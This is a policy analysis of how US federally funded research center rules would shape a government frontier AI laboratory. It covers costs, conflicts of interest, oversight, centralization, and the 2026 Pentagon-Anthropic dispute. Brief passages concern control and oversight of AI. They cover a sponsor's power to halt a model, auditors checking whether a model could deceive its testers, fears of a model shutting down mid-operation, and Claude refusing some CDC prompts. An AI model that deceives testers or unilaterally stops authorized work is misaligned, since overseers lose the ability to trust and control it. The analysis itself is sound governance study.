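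But such recruits would have a conflict of interest. The Institute for Defense Analyses could waive a financial interest in a company only if it was worth less than $15,000, and the average Anthropic holding is nearly 3,000 times that. A researcher who wanted to test models would have to sell their shares. This should be easier now that the shares trade publicly, but someone who expects the price to rise may be reluctant to sell.

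Recruiting would be easiest for a unit inside a developer, because the parent company could add stock to staff pay at its own expense. But the staff would then own shares in a company that gains from the sponsor's decisions about AI, which the conflict rules are supposed to prevent.

### Can the process keep up?

A new center takes about 18 months to set up. OpenAI, Google and Amazon each released a new model in the few weeks before December 4, 2026. A center announced that week would open in about June 2028. Its budget might also look very different by then. A sponsor has to ask Congress for money long before spending it, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

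The five-year term seems even longer. A sponsoring agreement signed in December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be coming up for its first renewal now. But this problem is easier to solve than the slow start. Five years is the maximum, so a sponsor could sign for one or two, and it can order new tasks at any time without changing the agreement. A testing center would mostly need a mission that did not name particular models or methods.

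Renewal would be harder for a government-only laboratory, because the sponsor has to consider whether anyone else could meet its needs. A laboratory with a fraction of OpenAI's budget would probably have a weaker model than OpenAI. The sponsor could then justify keeping the laboratory only if it provided something that companies could not or would not. Nolan reports that Anthropic is in a legal fight with the Department of War, and an official who has been through a dispute like that may prefer a weaker model that no company can withdraw.

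### Routes around the bar on new defense centers

A frontier AI developer could look for a sponsor outside the Defense Department. The Energy Department is the obvious choice for a laboratory that trains models. It already lets companies run its centers, it regularly pays for very large machines, and the defense ceiling does not apply to it. The Defense Department could then pay for particular projects as an outside customer.

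The other route is to use an existing center. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute could begin training larger models if its sponsor decided that the work fit its existing mission. This would save most of the 18 months, but two clauses in the 2026 act might get in the way. The ban on new buildings outside military bases would stop most defense centers from building a data center, although Lincoln Laboratory is on a base and the others could rent computing. The other clause bars the department from buying a supercomputer made outside the United States unless the secretary certifies that national security requires the purchase and no American manufacturer can supply the machine. Many advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and it is unclear from the clause whether assembling them in America would be enough.

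### How far could the terms bend?

The best argument for adapting the model is that the regulation does not impose most of these obstacles. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* lists few mandatory terms, and none of them limits a center's budget, its computing or the share of its work done by machines. The Defense Department insists on nonprofits under its own policy, and Congress sets the ceiling each year and could change it.

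A sponsor could use this freedom to build a more practical laboratory than one that trains every model from scratch. The Energy Department might own the data center and hire a nonprofit to run it. The laboratory would license a commercial model, including its weights, and train the model further on classified data. It would avoid most of the cost of matching OpenAI and could switch to a better model when one appeared. The sponsor could sign a two-year agreement, cap total spending, and use the existing exceptions to the pay limit to hire scarce specialists.

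This looks workable, and it resembles what MITRE proposed for its Federal Frontier Labs. But it depends on a company agreeing to hand over its most valuable asset and each new version of it. If the government could get those terms, it might not need a laboratory for much of the work, since the company could install the model on the agency's own secure computers. The case for adapting the rules is therefore strong for a laboratory that modifies commercial models, but weak for one meant to make the government independent of the companies that build them.

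### Which design fits best?

| | Testing center | Government-only laboratory | Unit inside a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | Tens of millions of dollars to about $130 million | Perhaps $5 billion | Lower, because the parent has a working model |
| Competition ban | Little to give up | Little to give up | Binds the unit but not the parent |
| Conflicts of interest | Few, without a commercial parent | Few, if it does not test rivals | Severe |
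| Staff-cost ceiling, if a defense center does the work | Covers much of the budget | Misses about nine-tenths | Not applicable, since the operator is a company |
| Recruiting | Hard for senior researchers | Hard, and it needs more of them | Easiest, because the parent can add stock |
| Time to start | About 18 months, or less at an existing center | Longer, because it also has to train a model | Shortest |

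The testing center fits these terms best. It needs access to several competitors' secrets without belonging to any of those companies, which is the situation the rules were written for, and it can use models that others have paid to train. Its main weakness is the pay cap, and a few dozen well-chosen exceptions would help a lot.

The unit inside a developer fits worst, although it would be the quickest to start. A bigger budget would not remove its conflicts of interest. The unit would be easier to defend if it only built models for its sponsor and never tested a rival's model or advised on what to buy. It would then be more like Sandia, though its parent would sell nearly the same product as the unit builds.

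The government-only laboratory would break none of the rules. Its supporters would have to persuade Congress to fund something the size of Sandia, and the laboratory's models might still be worse than the ones agencies can already buy.

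## Would these controls restrain a government AI laboratory?

The rules for federally funded centers would control a government AI laboratory's bidding, money and staff much more closely than its models. Officials and Congress wrote these rules in response to mostly commercial or financial complaints about the early centers.

| Rule | Harm it addresses | Effect on an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
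| Competition ban | Unfair advantage over companies | The laboratory could not bid for federal contracts |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Biased advice | Researchers could not assess a company whose shares they held |
| Mission statement and approval of tasks | Centers taking work that companies could do | The laboratory would need a reason for doing each task |
| Defense ceiling | Growth | A defense center would have to limit its staff costs, but probably not its computing |
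| Limits on fees and pay | Waste | The operator could not use its fee for certain gifts or cost overruns |
| Five-year review | Centers that outlast the need for them | The sponsor would have to justify keeping the laboratory |

A laboratory could follow all these rules and still train a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The regulation does not require a center to test its inventions for dangers or to stop work if a test finds one. A sponsor could add such terms to the sponsoring agreement, but it could also agree to remove them.

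The rules for federally funded research centers govern which tasks a center may do, but leave the sponsor's use of the results to other laws. This matters more for a general-purpose AI model than for a radar, which has a few predictable uses. An agency could commission a model to summarize intelligence reports and later use it to monitor Americans. The second use might not need a new task order, in which case the rules for centers wouldn't require anyone to approve it.

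The public would also learn little, because a center's duty to disclose is to its sponsor. If the work were classified, outsiders might know roughly what the laboratory cost but not what its models could do.

### What would the sponsor gain?

The government would still have much more control over such a laboratory than it has over a private developer. At a May 2026 hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials that companies, not government-funded laboratories, were leading in AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). The officials therefore had to manage relationships with firms they did not control.

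A commercial developer can decide whether to submit a model to the government's voluntary tests, whereas a center's sponsor could ask for failed experiments and worrying test results as well as the finished model. The laboratory would also have no shareholders pushing for an early release. That would remove one reason to hurry, but others would remain. Slotkin also described AI as a race with China in which it matters who gets the most capable system first.

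The sponsor could also stop the work. It can cancel a center's tasks within days, and the agreement could give the government ownership of the computers and the models' weights. Officials alarmed by a private company's model would find it much harder to shut down.

Inspectors general, GAO and Congress could investigate the laboratory. They have examined centers in detail, down to a single first-class ticket at MITRE. But most investigations concerned money, procedures or conflicts of interest, and the reports often came out a year or more after the events. Auditors would need different skills and faster access to determine whether a model could deceive its testers.

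Recent calls for more scrutiny have a similar commercial focus. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* describes a Ronald Reagan Institute proposal to audit military laboratories, federally funded centers and university-affiliated centers to check that they are not duplicating or competing with industry. The auditors might well object to a government laboratory that trained its own frontier models, but their reason would be that OpenAI already sells something similar.

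### The overseer is also the customer

The sponsor's powers restrain a laboratory only if the sponsor wants to use them. An agency that has spent billions of dollars on a model will want it to work, and an official who orders a delay will be holding up the agency's own program. The laboratory's staff would find it even harder to ask for a delay, because of the same pressures that can discourage a center from criticizing its sponsor.

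Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate agency. The commission had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The rules for federally funded centers do not separate these two roles.

Even a well-intentioned sponsor might have to rely on the laboratory's explanation of its own model if it had too few AI experts, the dependence the Bell Report warned about. The sponsor's power to terminate would also weaken as agencies built the model into their daily work, because closing the laboratory would then disrupt the sponsor too.

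### One project or several?

These problems would be more dangerous if the laboratory were the only organization allowed to build the most capable models. The most direct analysis of that possibility is *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), from the research group Forethought. It considers whether Western countries should combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hadshar and Davidson think combining it would probably require heavy involvement by the US government.

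The best argument for a single project is security. Foreign spies would have fewer organizations to attack, and the government could concentrate its protection on one. But several well-protected laboratories might also be secure enough, and a single project might give as many people access to secrets as several smaller ones would.

A single project could also reduce racing. Companies that fear losing to each other have a reason to cut safety tests short, and a merged project would remove that pressure within the West. The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining computing power could speed up American work and widen the US lead over China, which might let the project slow down for safety, but it might also persuade China to speed up. Hadshar and Davidson point out that bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could instead make a central project slower.

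The main argument against a single government laboratory is that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, an official who wants an AI system for an abusive purpose has to find a developer willing to cooperate, and employees at the others may notice and object. If there is only one, whoever controls the laboratory controls the most capable system. A sufficiently capable system could also do work that now requires many analysts, programmers and soldiers to cooperate, some of whom would refuse an illegal order.

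Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good, but tentatively guesses that this risk makes it bad. It recommends improving whichever arrangement emerges rather than making a central project more likely. That seems reasonable, since the security benefit depends on how well the government protects the project and the danger depends on who controls it.

A federally funded laboratory could be one developer among several rather than a central project. If it were, and if it were smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, it would add a competitor without removing any. Its sponsor would have a model that no company could withdraw, but it would not have a monopoly. The argument about power would be much stronger if the government also took over the companies or forbade them to train similar models.

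### What could Anthropic refuse?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what an independent supplier can do when it objects to how the government might use its model. The Pentagon began using a version of Anthropic's Claude designed for national security agencies in March 2025. That July it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the fall it asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses."

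According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

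On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

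The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, and rejected the retaliation claim. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)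 said the court would probably grant it.

The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. Lin's finding addresses the fear of remote sabotage, but a developer can also train a model to refuse requests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon could check for such refusals before deploying a model, and would need to do so with any supplier.

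#### Would a captive laboratory have the same choice?

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of the company's revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. But Anthropic estimated that the wider penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. When it asked for the rehearing, it argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

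A captive laboratory would get nearly all its income from the government, and the regulation gives it no explicit right to refuse a task because of how the sponsor will use the result. Its operator could give up the contract, as AT&T gave up Sandia, but a new operator would probably take over the same staff, computers and models, so the sponsor would lose little. The sponsor could also decide which requests the laboratory trains its models to refuse.

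An independent supplier's refusal also has limited effect. By March the Pentagon had deployed models from OpenAI and Google, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, expected minimal disruption from removing Anthropic's. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the removal was nearly complete for classified work. Anthropic could keep its own model out of uses it opposed but could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's. Its refusal did bring the disagreement into the open, whereas the public might never hear of an objection inside a classified laboratory.

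There is a good argument that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and another company might refuse for worse reasons. Amodei accepted that such decisions belong to the Pentagon. A captive laboratory would leave them with elected leaders and the officials they appoint, where most people would want them. But this arrangement protects the public only if the law already forbids the worst uses of AI, and Amodei argues that the law does not yet do this for surveillance.

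### Which added rules would help?

Congress could write limits on use into law, which would bind a captive laboratory, a commercial supplier and any replacement for either. It has restricted what federally funded centers may develop before. In 1993 it barred the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, from research that could lead to a new low-yield weapon. It repealed the ban ten years later, so such a limit lasts only as long as Congress supports it.

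A limit on use would also need enforcement, because illegal surveillance is easy to hide in a classified system. The national security version of Claude already records risk scores for users' prompts, although Anthropic cannot see them. A law could require a government laboratory to keep similar records for its models and let an inspector general read them.

An outside safety regulator would deal more directly with dangerous capabilities. The nuclear weapons laboratories have something close to one, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but the energy secretary can reject them. An AI regulator would be more useful if it could stop a training run.

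The Federation of American Scientists suggests some of the necessary parts in its plan for CAISI+, the expanded government testing office. It wants the White House to study whether the government needs an incident reporting system with subpoena powers like those of the agency that investigates plane crashes. It also wants GAO to assess CAISI+ after three years and the National Academies to review its scientific work. CAISI+ would be part of the Commerce Department, so it could be a reasonable check on an Energy Department laboratory but not on one that Commerce sponsored.

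Existing rules allow more than one sponsor, and agencies under the same president sometimes disagree. In September, for example, the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But the president can overrule both agencies. Foreign governments would be more independent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project between governments. They would have to share secrets they now guard from each other.

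Protected dissent would help with problems that only the staff can see. Federal law already prohibits reprisals against many contractor employees who report dangers or illegal conduct to Congress or an inspector general, with exceptions for intelligence work. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories have a stronger channel. Each year they assess the safety and reliability of the weapons they are responsible for, and the secretaries of energy and defense must send those assessments unchanged to the president, who forwards them to Congress. Congress could require an AI laboratory's director to report in the same way before the government deployed each new model, since a yearly report might come too late.
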